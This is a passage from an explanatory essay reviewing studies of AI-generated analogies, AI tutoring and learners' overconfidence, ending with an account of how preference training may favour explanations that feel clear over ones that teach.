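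A physics teacher whom the researchers interviewed offered an explanation for the difference. Some features of a concept like nuclear fission have everyday counterparts, such as falling dominoes for a chain reaction. Others, such as the conversion of mass into energy, come from mathematics and resemble nothing in daily life. A model that fits every feature into one story has to invent counterparts for these. The teacher advised using an analogy for only one aspect of a concept.

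GPT-4o was released in 2024, and newer models probably make fewer outright mistakes. But the teacher's point would still apply to a better model, because no everyday object converts noticeable amounts of mass into energy.

### The test with high school students

Shao and colleagues then gave four of the analogies to 49 first-year students, aged 15 to 17, who had not yet studied the concepts. The two biology analogies, on the immune response and blood sugar regulation, were sound. The physics analogy for wave-particle duality was the one with imaginary objects. The analogy for nuclear fission and fusion contained errors, and the researchers included it deliberately to cover the range of what the model produced.

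Half of the students received printed textbook explanations of the four concepts, and the other half received the same explanations with an analogy before each one. Everyone had 25 minutes to answer 20 multiple-choice questions, five on each concept, and to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. They kept the material in front of them, so the test measured how well they could use it rather than what they remembered. The researchers excluded five test papers with many blank answers, which left 22 students in each group.

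In biology, students with analogies got more questions right (p = .042), but in physics the researchers found no clear difference. Students with analogies were significantly more confident in both subjects. In both groups, confidence was a poor guide to performance, and its correlation with accuracy was never stronger than 0.2 for any concept.

The rise in physics confidence looks most like an illusion of understanding. Of the four concepts, wave-particle duality showed the clearest difference in confidence (p = .025), but students who saw the analogy were not significantly more accurate on it. In biology, some of the extra confidence may have been justified because scores rose too. Shao and colleagues describe the students as overconfident, but comparing confidence with accuracy requires first deciding what score each point on the 1-to-5 confidence scale corresponds to. Students whose confidence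 rose from 3 to 4 may have been underconfident before.

The weak correlation is also weaker evidence against analogies than it seems. It held for students who had only the textbook, so the analogies didn't cause it. It also compares different students on the same concept, so it doesn't measure relative accuracy, which was lower in the experiments by Wiley and colleagues. Shao and colleagues didn't report relative accuracy.

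The biology result is encouraging but tentative. Testing both biology and physics makes a false positive more likely, and the standard correction would lower the significance threshold from .05 to .025, which the biology result (p = .042) does not meet. The biology analogies were also better than the physics ones, so the study can't show whether analogies help more in biology or whether sound analogies help more than flawed ones.

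The four students interviewed from the analogy group suggested another reason for the difference. They said the physics explanations were short enough to understand directly, whereas the biology ones were long, so an analogy provided a useful overview. One said it helped to "quickly identify key terms". If so, the analogies may have worked mostly as summaries. Giving a third group a short literal summary before each explanation would show whether the comparison itself added anything.

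### A missing step in the immune response

On one question about the immune response, the group with the analogy scored 27 percentage points lower, a difference of six students out of 22. Their wrong answers suggested that some thought plasma cells recognise antigens, the molecules that mark an invader as foreign. According to the textbook, antigen-presenting cells such as B cells recognise the antigen, and plasma cells release the antibodies that help to eliminate it. The analogy covered the release of antibodies but not the recognition of antigens, and some students who relied on it seem to have assumed that plasma cells did both.

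The correct answer was in the textbook explanation just below the analogy. Two of the four students interviewed from this group said they read the analogy first, answered the questions, and didn't go back to the textbook if the analogy seemed to make the answer clear. Griffin and colleagues suspected that their geology readers did something similar.

Six students on one question out of 20 is weak statistical evidence, because chance could easily produce one gap like this. But the pattern of wrong answers and the interviews both support the same explanation, which makes it more believable than the number alone would. Some students said in their interviews that the fission analogy was wrong. The researchers had classed this analogy as correct, and its flaw was an omission, so it gave students no false statement to notice. Checking an AI tutor's analogies for false statements would have caught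 the fission analogy but missed the omission in this one.

### What teachers changed

In the second part of the study, the physics teacher and a biology teacher used GPT-4o's analogies in their own lessons for a week. Each taught two classes of 25 students, one with the analogies and one in the usual way. The model had written four analogies for physics and nine for biology, most of them about a single aspect of a concept. The teachers used six and reworded three of those.

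Some of the changes were small. GPT-4o had compared antibodies to security guards who "eliminate" intruders, and the biology teacher had the guards capture them instead, as real guards would. The physics teacher replaced a jigsaw puzzle with the pixels of a screen because students know screens better. The biology teacher also rejected a high-speed elevator as an analogy for how proteins speed up reactions. Students might have confused this function with how proteins transport things, because elevators carry people and the lesson already used a conveyor belt to explain transport.

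One replacement analogy matched the chemistry more closely than the original. GPT-4o had compared amino acids joining into a chain to putting building materials together. The teacher felt that this missed the essential point, that each new bond releases a molecule of water. The teacher instead asked the class how to connect three classrooms in a row. They would have to knock down two walls, just as three amino acids lose two water molecules when they form two bonds. Students who understand this analogy can work out how many water molecules ten amino acids would lose, which they couldn't do from the building materials analogy.

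The physics teacher reported that the class with analogies scored nearly 20% higher on a ten-question homework assignment, mainly because the other class confused average and instantaneous velocity on the two hardest questions. In biology, most students in the analogy class could summarise what proteins do, while many in the other class copied phrases from the textbook. The biology teacher saw no clear difference between the classes on simpler topics.

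These results are promising, but they come from one week and two teachers who knew which condition each class was in and were trying out something new. No class received the unrevised analogies, so we can't tell how much the revisions contributed, although Shao and colleagues credit the teachers' involvement with making the analogies safe to use. They also didn't measure students' confidence during these lessons, so teachers may have improved the analogies without making students any better at judging what they had understood.

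The teachers did not correct for every danger either. When the researchers showed them a six-step model for teaching with analogies, the physics teacher agreed with most of it but not with pointing out how the analogy differs from the concept when introducing that concept. The biology teacher took a more useful approach in a later trial of a tool for writing analogies, saving some of the faulty ones so that students could look for the errors.

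### Confidence with personalised analogies

A model can also fit an analogy to the learner's interests, which a textbook can't do. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Generated Personalized Analogies to Foster AI Literacy in Adult Novices*, tested this with 60 adults who read about two machine learning methods. One group read standard explanations with generic analogies from a free online course. The other group read material that included analogies GPT-4 had based on each person's knowledge and interests.

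People improved about equally on a multiple-choice quiz whether they were given generic analogies (2.64 points) or personalised ones (2.56 points). But those with personalised analogies enjoyed the material more, said they had grasped the ideas faster, and were much more confident that they could explain them to someone else. Judged by the quiz alone, their extra confidence would look like an illusion of understanding.

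The participants also wrote explanations before and after the lesson, and experts scored them.

| Average expert score | Generic analogies, before | Generic analogies, after | Personalised analogies, before | Personalised analogies, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 0.92 | 1.99 | 1.05 | 2.81 |
| Accuracy | 1.02 | 2.06 | 1.00 | 1.87 |
| Application | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 2.04 |

People with personalised analogies had said that they could explain the ideas, and their explanations did score higher for understanding and application. So their extra confidence was at least partly deserved, and the quiz may have missed what they had gained. However, their explanations were slightly less accurate, and readers, even experts, may overrate explanations that retell a vivid analogy. The paper's statistics are another reason for caution, because it repeats the quiz gains with a minus sign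 where it should give their test statistics.

Ye and Wu (2025), in *Can LLMs Teach Human Learners to Understand Concepts Through Analogies?*, also had models adapt analogies to the learner, and report a notable improvement on multiple-choice questions. Their learners included real people and simulated students, which are language models playing the part of students. We can learn much about illusions of understanding only from the real people. A simulated student may already have seen the concept many times in its training data, so a correct answer doesn't show that the analogy taught it anything. It also lacks the everyday experience, of kitchens or football for example, that a person might mistake for knowledge of physics. Simulated students may still be useful for comparing one analogy with another.

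In ordinary use, a tutor rarely gets a quiz result, so it has to rely on what the learner says next. Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues (2026), in *Micro-Level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions*, analysed conversations between university students and a tutor based on GPT-4o mini. At 1,718 points where a student was confused, they examined the tutor's reply and the student's next message. Students were more likely to show understanding after a reply with an analogy, comparison or example. After longer replies they were less likely to show understanding and more likely to be confused again.

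The study counted correct use of the idea as "understanding", but also remarks such as "I see" and "that makes sense". A student who has just read that magma rises like oil above vinegar might well write either remark. The study also grouped analogies with worked examples, which were probably common in a course with programming assignments. It shows that concrete explanations tend to come before signs of satisfaction, but not how often the satisfied students had understood the idea.

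### Students who make their own analogies

Students can ask a model for an analogy on a topic they choose. In *Like a Nesting Doll*, Bernstein, Denny and colleagues (2024) studied 385 analogies that first-year programming students in New Zealand had made with ChatGPT. The analogies had to explain recursion, in which a function calls itself on a smaller version of the same problem. The students' example was a function that prints a word backwards. Given "cat", it calls itself on "at", then prints "c" once that call has finished.

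When students left the topic to ChatGPT, it used 48 topics in 169 analogies, and nearly a third of the analogies were about Russian nesting dolls. The 226 analogies for which students named a topic covered 169 topics. The two groups add up to 395 analogies, so one of the paper's counts must be slightly off. Students liked the activity. In a sample of 150 comments, only eight contained anything negative, and several students said they had not really understood recursion until they read the analogies.

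A personal topic doesn't guarantee that an analogy fits the concept, though. In one analogy that the paper presents as engaging and insightful, a Pokémon trainer collects balls with letters inside, puts them in a backpack, and later opens them from last to first. The story explains why the letters come out backwards, but nothing in it stands for a function that calls itself. An ordinary loop and a pile of letters would also reverse the order. The nesting dolls are less original but closer to recursion, because opening each doll reveals a smaller one to open in the same way, until you reach one that doesn't open.

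A teacher could test whether the difference matters by asking what happens if the function prints the first letter before it calls itself. The function would then print "cat" forwards, but a student who learned from the Pokémon story that recursion means going through a collection backwards would probably get this wrong. Bernstein and colleagues gave no such test, but they warn that an inaccurate analogy could lead to "memorable misconceptions". They also cite earlier computing education research which found that poor analogies do no more harm than having no analogy. Even if that holds on average, the question about plasma cells suggests that students can still do worse on the specific point an analogy leaves out.

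Students can also write analogies on their own, but most don't unless asked. In *Examining Student and AI Generated Personalized Analogies in Introductory Physics*, Sirnoorkar, Allen and colleagues (2025) had 839 American physics students explain a curve to an imaginary seven- or eight-year-old. The curve shows how the energy of two atoms depends on the distance between them. The energy is high when the atoms are squeezed together, lowest at a certain distance, and then rises and levels off as they move apart. Only 38% of the students used an analogy, while an AI system asked for the same explanation used one in 96% of its answers. The AI might use fewer when answering an adult's ordinary question, since a request to explain something to a young child invites comparisons.

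An AI's analogy can be charming and still leave out half of the physics. One described two friends playing tug-of-war who feel more attracted as they get closer, until they reach their happiest spot. It left out what happens if they get too close, so a child would have no reason to expect the energy curve to rise steeply there. One student compared the atoms to a cat by a campfire. The cat burns if it gets too close and feels no warmth if it is too far away, and pulling it from the best spot takes effort. This analogy covers every part of the curve, including the energy needed to separate the atoms. The model's literal explanations could also be wrong, as when one put the energy at a maximum where it is lowest.

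When Sirnoorkar and colleagues told the students to explain the curve through one of their own interests, 96% produced an analogy, on topics as varied as basketball and beekeeping. Many found it hard, and some said the attempt had shown them how little they understood the curve. Rozenblit and Keil's participants had a similar experience when they had to explain a zipper. Students may lose this benefit if a model writes the analogy for them. Sirnoorkar and colleagues didn't test whether anyone learned more as a result.

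Writing an analogy also made students' mistakes easier to see. One student compared the curve to the plot of a story, with the climax at the point where potential energy "peaks". The curve has a valley there, so the student had apparently turned it upside down. A teacher who read that answer would know what to correct, but would have had no way to detect the mistake if the student had only read a model's analogy and said it made sense.

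## What the conversation with an AI tutor adds

When an AI tutor explains why magma rises by comparing it to salad dressing, both the analogy and the conversation could inflate the learner's confidence. The learner asks in their own words, gets a polished answer within seconds, and can always ask for another. To separate the two effects, researchers would need four groups of learners, with each group getting the explanation either with or without the analogy, and either from a chatbot or on a page.

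The experiments below varied the conversation but not the analogy, so they concern AI explanations in general. Some studied problem solving with AI's help, and the last two used videos without any AI. Their results apply to analogies only if learners treat a tutor's analogies much like the rest of its answers, which is plausible but an assumption.

### The same text from a chatbot and on a page

*Fulfilling Curiosity with AI* (Aslanov and Felmer, 2025) came closest to isolating the effect of asking. Aslanov and Felmer gave 102 university students four general-knowledge questions, such as how zippers work, for which ChatGPT-4.5 had already written detailed explanations. One group put the questions to a customised ChatGPT, which returned the prepared explanations. A second group read the same explanations on a screen without knowing where they came from, and a third group got no explanation.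 The students rated from 1 to 7 how good an explanation they could give, wrote it, and then rated what they had written.

Ratings fell most in the chatbot group, by 0.54 points more than among the readers (p = .030) and 0.90 points more than among the students who had seen no explanation (p < .001). The readers' ratings therefore fell about 0.36 points more than those of the students who had seen no explanation. Reading an explanation may itself have widened the gap between what students expected to write and what they managed, although a difference of that size could be due to chance in this study.

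The chatbot students also wrote shorter explanations than the readers. According to the full paper, *Overconfidence without Understanding*, their explanations were less accurate too.

Both groups read the same text, so the difference between them must come from how they received it. If the chatbot had written its own answers, they might have been vaguer than the readers' texts or contained a catchier analogy, and either could have produced the difference.

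Unlike the readers, the chatbot students had typed a question and knew that ChatGPT was answering. They may have read less carefully because they trusted the source, or because an answer they had asked for already felt like their own. Telling another group of readers that ChatGPT wrote the text would help separate these explanations.

It is also unclear how much of the larger drop came from inflated predictions. A student's rating can fall sharply because the prediction was too high or because the student wrote a poor explanation. The chatbot group wrote less accurate explanations, so they had probably learned less from the same text and had not lowered their predictions to match. That is an illusion of understanding, but shallow reading may have caused it more than any extra confidence from the chat.

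The chatbot only gave prepared answers, so the experiment tested asking for an explanation but not discussing one. With an ordinary AI tutor, a learner can say "I don't see why density matters" and get a reply to that. Such follow-ups are the main reason to expect a conversation to teach better than a page of text.

### AI summaries and web search

Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun compared learning from AI with searching the web. Their paper, *Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants. Hedrih (2026) describes several of them in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*. In the first, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted advice on planting a vegetable garden. They learned about the subject from either Google or ChatGPT and then wrote the advice.

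People who used ChatGPT spent less time learning and less time writing. Across the experiments, advice based on AI summaries was shorter and less original, and the texts resembled one another more. Other people were also less likely to adopt the advice.

In the second experiment, 1,979 people could each type only one query, and everyone got the same results, shown either as a series of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. As in Aslanov and Felmer's study, the difference can't be due to the facts people were given. Yun's explanation, in an article from his university, NMSU, is that people who search have to compare sources and put the pieces together, whereas a summary has already done this for them.

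Sparse advice is only indirect evidence that a person knows little. Someone who knows a lot about tomatoes may write three lines because they don't feel like writing more, especially when their pay doesn't depend on the quality of the advice. A test on growing vegetables would have measured knowledge more directly.

People who learned from AI summaries reported learning fewer new things than those who searched. This suggests that AI doesn't always make people feel they understand more, and that if these learners' knowledge really was shallower, they had noticed it.

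Aslanov and Felmer's students rated how much they had learned rather than how well they could explain the topic, and they seem not to have noticed the difference. Asking people how much they learned invites them to think about their effort, and twenty minutes of searching feels like more learning than reading one paragraph. If they are asked how well they could explain something, the question invites them to think about how clear the explanation was. Someone could truthfully say that they learned little from a summary and still overestimate how well they could explain how a zipper works. The comparison groups also differed, since following links takes more work than reading a finished text.

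### Doing well while the AI is helping

Some of the best-known evidence on AI and overconfidence comes from a study of problem solving rather than learning. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people in the United States 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test. Participants had ChatGPT open beside the questions and had to use it at least once for each. They averaged about 13 correct answers, three more than people who had taken the same test without AI in earlier research, but they thought they had got about 17 right.

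A second experiment, with 452 people, included a group who worked without AI and offered everyone a bonus for estimating their score correctly. The AI group again scored higher and overestimated how well they had done, despite the bonus. In the unaided group, the weakest participants overestimated most, as usually happens, but in the AI group, strong and weak participants overestimated by similar amounts.

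Fernandes and colleagues also measured whether people were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. They used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 1 means that every right answer was rated above every wrong one, and 0.5 means that confidence was no better than chance at telling them apart. The measure resembles relative accuracy but compares answers instead of topics. The AUC was low when people used AI. Dolan (2025) adds in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* that most participants simply pasted in the questions and accepted the replies.

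These people misjudged a score that they and ChatGPT had produced together. They weren't tested on new problems without ChatGPT, so we can't tell from the experiments whether they had learned any logic or thought they had. A better model could make this kind of overestimation disappear without teaching them any more logic. ChatGPT alone scored higher than the people using it, and if it had got every question right, people who copied its answers and guessed that they had scored 17 would have underestimated their score.

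In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) took the AI away to measure what nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey had learned. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the experiment covered about fifty classrooms in grades nine to eleven, with four 90-minute sessions on topics that made up about 15% of the semester's mathematics.

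Some students practised with only their textbook and notes. Others also had GPT Base, an interface much like ordinary ChatGPT, instructed only to act as a mathematics tutor. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. Everyone then took an exam without AI.

| Practice with | Score in practice, compared with textbook group | Score in exam, compared with textbook group |
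|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

The percentages are relative to the textbook group's average. If that group had averaged 30 marks out of 100 in both practice and the exam, GPT Base students would have averaged about 44 in practice and 25 in the exam, and GPT Tutor students about 68 and 30.

Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used GPT Base as a "crutch", letting it solve problems they were supposed to learn from. Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where some of the researchers work, reports that students who used AI, including the high achievers, were too optimistic about what they had learned.

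GPT Tutor's hints prevented the harm, but students who used it did no better on the exam than the textbook group, even though they scored more than twice as high in practice. A student would have good reason to feel successful after that practice but would be wrong to expect a better exam result. A developer who judged the tutor by how many problems students solved while using it would make the same mistake.

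Beginners may be most at risk. Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), a review of the evidence, notes that GPT Base did the most harm to the weakest students in the Turkish experiment. It also describes experiments by Lehmann and colleagues in which using a language model while learning Python programming did the most harm to students who started with the least knowledge. Those students afterwards rated their own skills higher than their graded work justified.

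### When the explanation is wrong

An explanation can also mislead people while they still have it in front of them. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in which 111 novice medical students made diagnoses with correct AI explanations, misleading ones or none. Misleading explanations made the diagnoses less accurate, and correct ones did not significantly improve them compared with no explanation.

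With misleading explanations, the students' confidence also didn't distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones, so they couldn't use it to decide which diagnoses to check. Students can similarly fail to notice a missing step, as Shao and colleagues' students seem to have done when reading the immune system analogy.

Teng and colleagues conclude that false explanations harm more than correct ones help. The trial is stronger evidence of the harm than of this difference. A significant loss and a non-significant gain do not show that the loss is larger, and a trial of 111 people could easily miss a modest gain. The researchers also included the misleading explanations deliberately, so the result doesn't show how often a current model would produce one. Because the trial measured diagnostic accuracy, it is better evidence about relying on AI than about what students would remember later.

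### When an AI tutor teaches better than a class

The most favourable trial for AI tutors comes from a Harvard physics course. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025) compared a tutor they had designed using principles from teaching research with a class in which experienced instructors had students work actively on the material. This is a demanding comparison because active classes are a recommended alternative to lectures.

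The 194 students studied surface tension one week and fluid flow the next. In the first week, half worked with the AI tutor at home while the other half went to class, and in the second week they swapped. Because each student used both methods, stronger students in one group are unlikely to explain the result. The students took a test before and after each lesson.

Students averaged 2.75 before the lesson, according to the paper's figures as quoted in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning: a re-analysis* (2026). The Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) reports that they averaged 4.4 after the lesson with the tutor and 3.6 after the lesson in class. The average gain was therefore about 1.65 points with the tutor, just under double the 0.85 points in class. The paper claims that the median gain was more than double with the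 tutor. The students also took less time with the tutor and felt more engaged and motivated.

A pleasant lesson with an AI can also be effective. In this trial, feeling engaged went along with learning more, whereas in the Turkish trial, success during practice was misleading.

But the students took the test right after the lesson, and the AI group's lead may shrink with time, as the benefit of comparing cases did. The preprint *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* lists survey questions on engagement, enjoyment, motivation and growth mindset, none of which measured how well students thought they understood the material. The trial therefore can't show whether students who learned more were also better at judging what they had learned. The two lessons also differed in much more than the conversation, since students took the AI lesson at home at their own pace and the other in a full classroom.

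The Harvard and Turkish results conflict less than they seem to. At Harvard, the AI tutor delivered the lesson, and its designers had planned what students would do in it. In Turkey, students used the AI while practising, so an ordinary chatbot could do the work that was meant to teach them. A bare answer is also more useful to a student with a page of equations to finish than to a physics student who wants to understand surface tension.

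Reviews of many trials are also inconclusive. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* combines 12 randomized trials of language models as personal learning aids, with 955 students in total. On average, the models raised knowledge test scores by 0.53 standard deviations. But the next trial's effect would probably fall between −0.81 and 1.88, so a similar tool could plausibly lower scores or raise them by a large amount. The review rates the certainty of the evidence as very low.

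Microsoft's review finds the same disagreement across education more widely, with some analyses reporting large benefits and others none. It also notes that in an analysis of 69 experiments with ChatGPT, the measures of higher-order thinking were students' own reports. If AI makes people overrate their understanding, the illusion would appear as a benefit in those reports.

AI doesn't always produce overconfidence. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) had 704 people predict their score on a final test after learning with or without AI. All five groups scored higher on average than they had predicted. The group without AI underestimated its score by 0.93 questions, and the group with an ordinary AI assistant by 0.53. The other three groups, which used AI along with feedback or rewards meant to keep them thinking, fell in between.

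The AI users were a little less modest, but the overall difference between groups was not significant. People in both groups had a fair idea of which answers were right. AUC was 0.75 without AI and 0.70 with the ordinary assistant, which was also not a significant difference.

This is good evidence that contact with AI doesn't always leave people overconfident. But the underestimation may only reflect an easy test, so the difference between the two groups is more useful. That difference, 0.40 questions, suggests more confidence with AI, but it is small and uncertain.

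### Asking learners to explain it back

An AI tutor's explanation can hide a gap in the learner's understanding, and the obvious remedy is to make the learner use the explanation. Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides built a system called Deep3 to compare several ways of doing this in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026). They randomly assigned 85 people, mostly students, to one of four chatbots based on the same language model.

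The baseline chatbot gave a full answer, as ordinary chatbots do. The second chatbot asked users to explain in their own words what they had understood, then gave feedback. The third presented counterarguments and common misconceptions for users to respond to. The fourth guided users through a problem in small steps and held back the solution.

Every participant did two tasks. They had six to eight minutes to learn an academic concept and 10 to 15 minutes to solve a puzzle about coins and a balance scale. After each task, they rated their understanding from 1 to 5 and answered an open question, which a researcher graded.

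On the concept, baseline users rated their understanding at an average of 4.65 on a 1-to-5 scale and scored 1.90 out of 3. Those who explained it back rated themselves lower, at 4.32, and scored higher, at 2.36. Eleftheriou and colleagues call this an "underconfidence effect", but the numbers don't really show underconfidence. If the rating scale is converted to 0 to 100%, baseline users rated themselves at 91% and scored 63%, while those who explained back rated themselves at 83% and scored 79%. This conversion is somewhat arbitrary, but it suggests that explaining back brought confidence close to performance without pushing it below, and that about two-thirds of the narrowing came from better scores.

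Those better scores are uncertain, because the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = .073). Only the chatbot with guided steps clearly beat the baseline, and only on the puzzle (p = .002, large effect size of 1.14). The paper also describes the gain from counterarguments on the puzzle as significant, although the corrected p-value it reports is .080.

The baseline chatbot also gave one long answer, whereas the others usually kept to one or two paragraphs and let users generate summaries and quizzes. Either shorter answers or quizzes could have improved scores without any explaining, hints or counterarguments. The researchers recruited many participants through their personal networks and ran no later test.

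The third chatbot asked users about 2.5 questions per task that challenged their thinking, but they answered only 0.8 of them. They also reported little frustration, perhaps because they could skip these questions. Users of the fourth chatbot rarely used the buttons for hints and solutions, so its advantage probably came from how it conducted the conversation.

This study and the Turkish experiment together make a fairly good case for guiding learners instead of giving them answers. In both, students who had used a chatbot that gave hints did better afterwards than students whose chatbot gave answers. Neither study shows that a chatbot that gives hints is better than no AI, because the GPT Tutor students in the Turkish experiment only matched the textbook group, and Deep3 had no group without a chatbot.

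### When explaining backfires

Lepennetier, Fleury and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-Assisted Learning*, expected an explanation task to help but found the opposite. Three groups of mechanical engineering and computer science students learned how wind turbines work. One read an 18-page document, one talked to an AI, and one did a short self-explanation task before talking to the AI. Each group then judged what they had learned and took memory and transfer tests.

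The third group did worse on transfer than the other two, and the harm was greatest among students who knew little about the subject. Overconfidence showed only a slight tendency to differ between the groups on the memory test and no difference on transfer, so this experiment gives little evidence that talking to an AI produces a stronger illusion than reading a document.

It probably matters when students are asked to explain. Deep3 asked users to explain something they had just read and then corrected them. The prompts that helped readers of analogies judge their own understanding also came with a text to check. Lepennetier and colleagues asked for the explanation before the conversation, when a newcomer to wind turbines had almost nothing to explain. Such a student might commit to a wrong idea, such as that the wind turns the blades only by pushing them, and then read the AI's answers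 as confirming it. Or the student might be tired or discouraged before the lesson began. These are guesses, but either would explain why the students with the least knowledge suffered most.

### Tasks after an explainer video

Even a task that comes after the explanation may lower confidence without teaching anything. *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer, 2025) reports two experiments with future primary school teachers at a German university. The students watched a seven-and-a-half-minute video on energy, including how it changes form and why the total stays the same. The experiments didn't use an AI tutor or study analogies, but a video, like a tutor's answer, is a smooth explanation that requires nothing of the learner.

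After the video, students rated statements such as "I need to learn more on the concept of energy". In the first experiment, one group then spent up to 30 minutes applying the ideas to new cases, including a car driving uphill with friction. The other group had no task. Both groups took a 20-question test of their understanding of energy.

The task lowered students' average rating of their own understanding from 3.60 to 3.30 on a five-point scale, while the group without a task had rated itself at 3.59. But the task did not improve test scores. Students who did it answered 49% of the questions correctly, compared with 50% for those without a task.

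Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer argue that students also became better judges of their understanding, because belief and test scores correlated at .36 after the task and .21 without it. With about 90 people in each group, that difference could easily be chance. These correlations, like the one in Shao and colleagues' study, also don't measure relative accuracy. A simpler possible explanation for the fall in ratings is the general loss of confidence that Meyers found after people tried to explain a helicopter. Some of the fall may have nothing to do with the task, because the two ratings used somewhat different statements and the group without a task never gave a second rating.

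The second experiment added a group with an easier task, restating the video's content. It also retested students about a month later, although many had dropped out by then.

| | Applied the ideas | Restated the video | Video only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test score a month before the video | 41% | 44% | 29% |
| Test score the same day | 57% | 60% | 49% |
| Test score a month later | 51% | 61% | 42% |
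| Belief after the video | 3.57 | 3.70 | 3.57 |
| Belief after the task | 3.21 | 3.53 | No task |
| Belief a month later | 3.10 | 2.92 | 2.49 |

Applying the ideas lowered students' belief that they understood the video more than restating them did, probably because students can restate a video from memory. There is again no evidence in the test scores that either task taught students more than watching the video alone. Students who only watched the video scored lowest afterwards, but they had also started lowest, and they improved by 20 percentage points, compared with 16 in each of the other groups.

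A month later, the video-only group had the lowest belief in their own understanding. Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer suggest that these students judged themselves more critically because they knew more beforehand, but the paper's results show that they knew less. It is more likely that their confidence faded without a task to lower it. Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer still see a lasting benefit of the tasks, since belief and knowledge by then correlated at .50 among students who had done one and at .03 among those who had not. Only 31 and 17 students, respectively, remained in these groups, too few to be sure that the correlations differ.

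These tasks lacked feedback. Students uploaded their answers, but nobody told them whether they had the energy of the car right, so they could discover that the question was hard but not what they had misunderstood. An AI tutor can easily provide this feedback, which is a better reason to want a conversation than the speed of the first answer. After explaining why magma rises, it could ask where the magma will stop, wait for an answer, and reply to what the learner wrote. Deep3's second chatbot worked roughly like this.

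## Why raters may reward analogies that only feel clear

An AI tutor that asks where magma will stop rising makes the learner work harder than one that just explains. During training, people choose between answers, and their choices partly determine whether a model tends to ask or explain, and whether it says what the oil and vinegar in its analogy stand for. Most of these people didn't need to learn from either answer.

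### How preference training works

A rater reads a question, such as "Why does magma rise?", and two answers from the model, then picks one on the spot. Suppose answer A says that magma rises through rock as oil rises above vinegar. Answer B makes the same comparison, but adds that the vinegar stands for the surrounding rock, that the oil rises because it is less dense, and that magma should therefore tend to stall where the rock is no denser than the magma.

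Raters can't compare every answer a model might write, so developers use their choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score, r. Many reward models connect scores to choices with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

P is the probability that a rater chooses A, and it depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, P is 50%, and if A scores one point more than B, P is 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

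The language model, which researchers call the policy at this stage, then writes new answers. The reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Without any restraint, the policy could drift into odd text that happens to score well, so developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The policy is then trying to maximise

average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

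KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best compromise between the two terms has a simple form:

probability after training ∝ probability before training × exp(r / β)

These formulas contain no term for learning. Information about how well an answer teaches could enter only through the rater's choice, which is made before anyone has tried to use the explanation. A developer could recruit raters who don't know why magma rises, ask them a day later where it would stall, and record which answer they had read. Ordinary preference training doesn't include any of these steps. Many raters also already know the subject, which helps them spot errors but prevents them from noticing whether an explanation would have taught them anything.

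### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 70% of raters choose the smooth answer A over the mapped answer B. The reward model then scores A higher than B by ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. The starting model writes each answer half the time, and β is 0.3. After training, the policy favours A by exp(0.85 / 0.3), or about 17 to 1, so it writes A about 94% of the time.

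Suppose that learners who read A average 0.3 on a transfer test and those who read B average 0.6. Training then lowers the average across learners from 0.45 to 0.94 × 0.3 + 0.06 × 0.6, or about 0.32. This result depends heavily on how the raters split between A and B.

| Raters who choose A | Reward gap, A minus B | Policy writes A | Average transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.85 | 6% | 0.58 |
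| 50% | 0 | 50% | 0.45 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 66% | 0.40 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 94% | 0.32 |

With β at 1, the policy would reproduce the raters' 70–30 split, but at 0.3 training exaggerates their preference, so even a slight preference for A lowers the average noticeably. The formula also gives the same result whether all raters mildly prefer A or they disagree about which is better. If three in ten raters were novices who needed the mapping, the policy would still write it only 6% of the time.

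The result also depends on how often the starting model writes the mapped answer. If it did so only 5% of the time, the trained policy would do so just 47% of the time, even if 70% of raters preferred that answer. A starting rate this low is plausible because models learn from text like the textbooks in the count, where four in five of the geoscience analogies had no mapping.

In real training, a model can write any number of answers, the reward model scores some of them wrongly, and developers stop before the policy reaches the ideal compromise. But the example still shows that preference training has no built-in bias against learning. Its effect on learning depends on whether the qualities raters like are more common in answers that teach more. If A had been the answer that taught more, the same training would have raised the average to 0.58.

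### When students learn more but feel they learn less

The example assumed that people prefer the answer that teaches less. Some of the best evidence that this can happen comes from physics classes that involved no AI and didn't test analogies. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) taught 149 Harvard students one class on static equilibrium and another on fluids. One group had passive teaching first and then active teaching, and the other group had the reverse.

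In the passive classes, the instructor explained the material and solved the problems as fluently as possible while students filled in the answers on a handout. In the active classes, students first tried the same problems in small groups, and then the instructor gave them the same solutions. Both kinds of class used the same slides and handouts. At the end of each class, students filled in a survey and then answered 12 multiple-choice questions.

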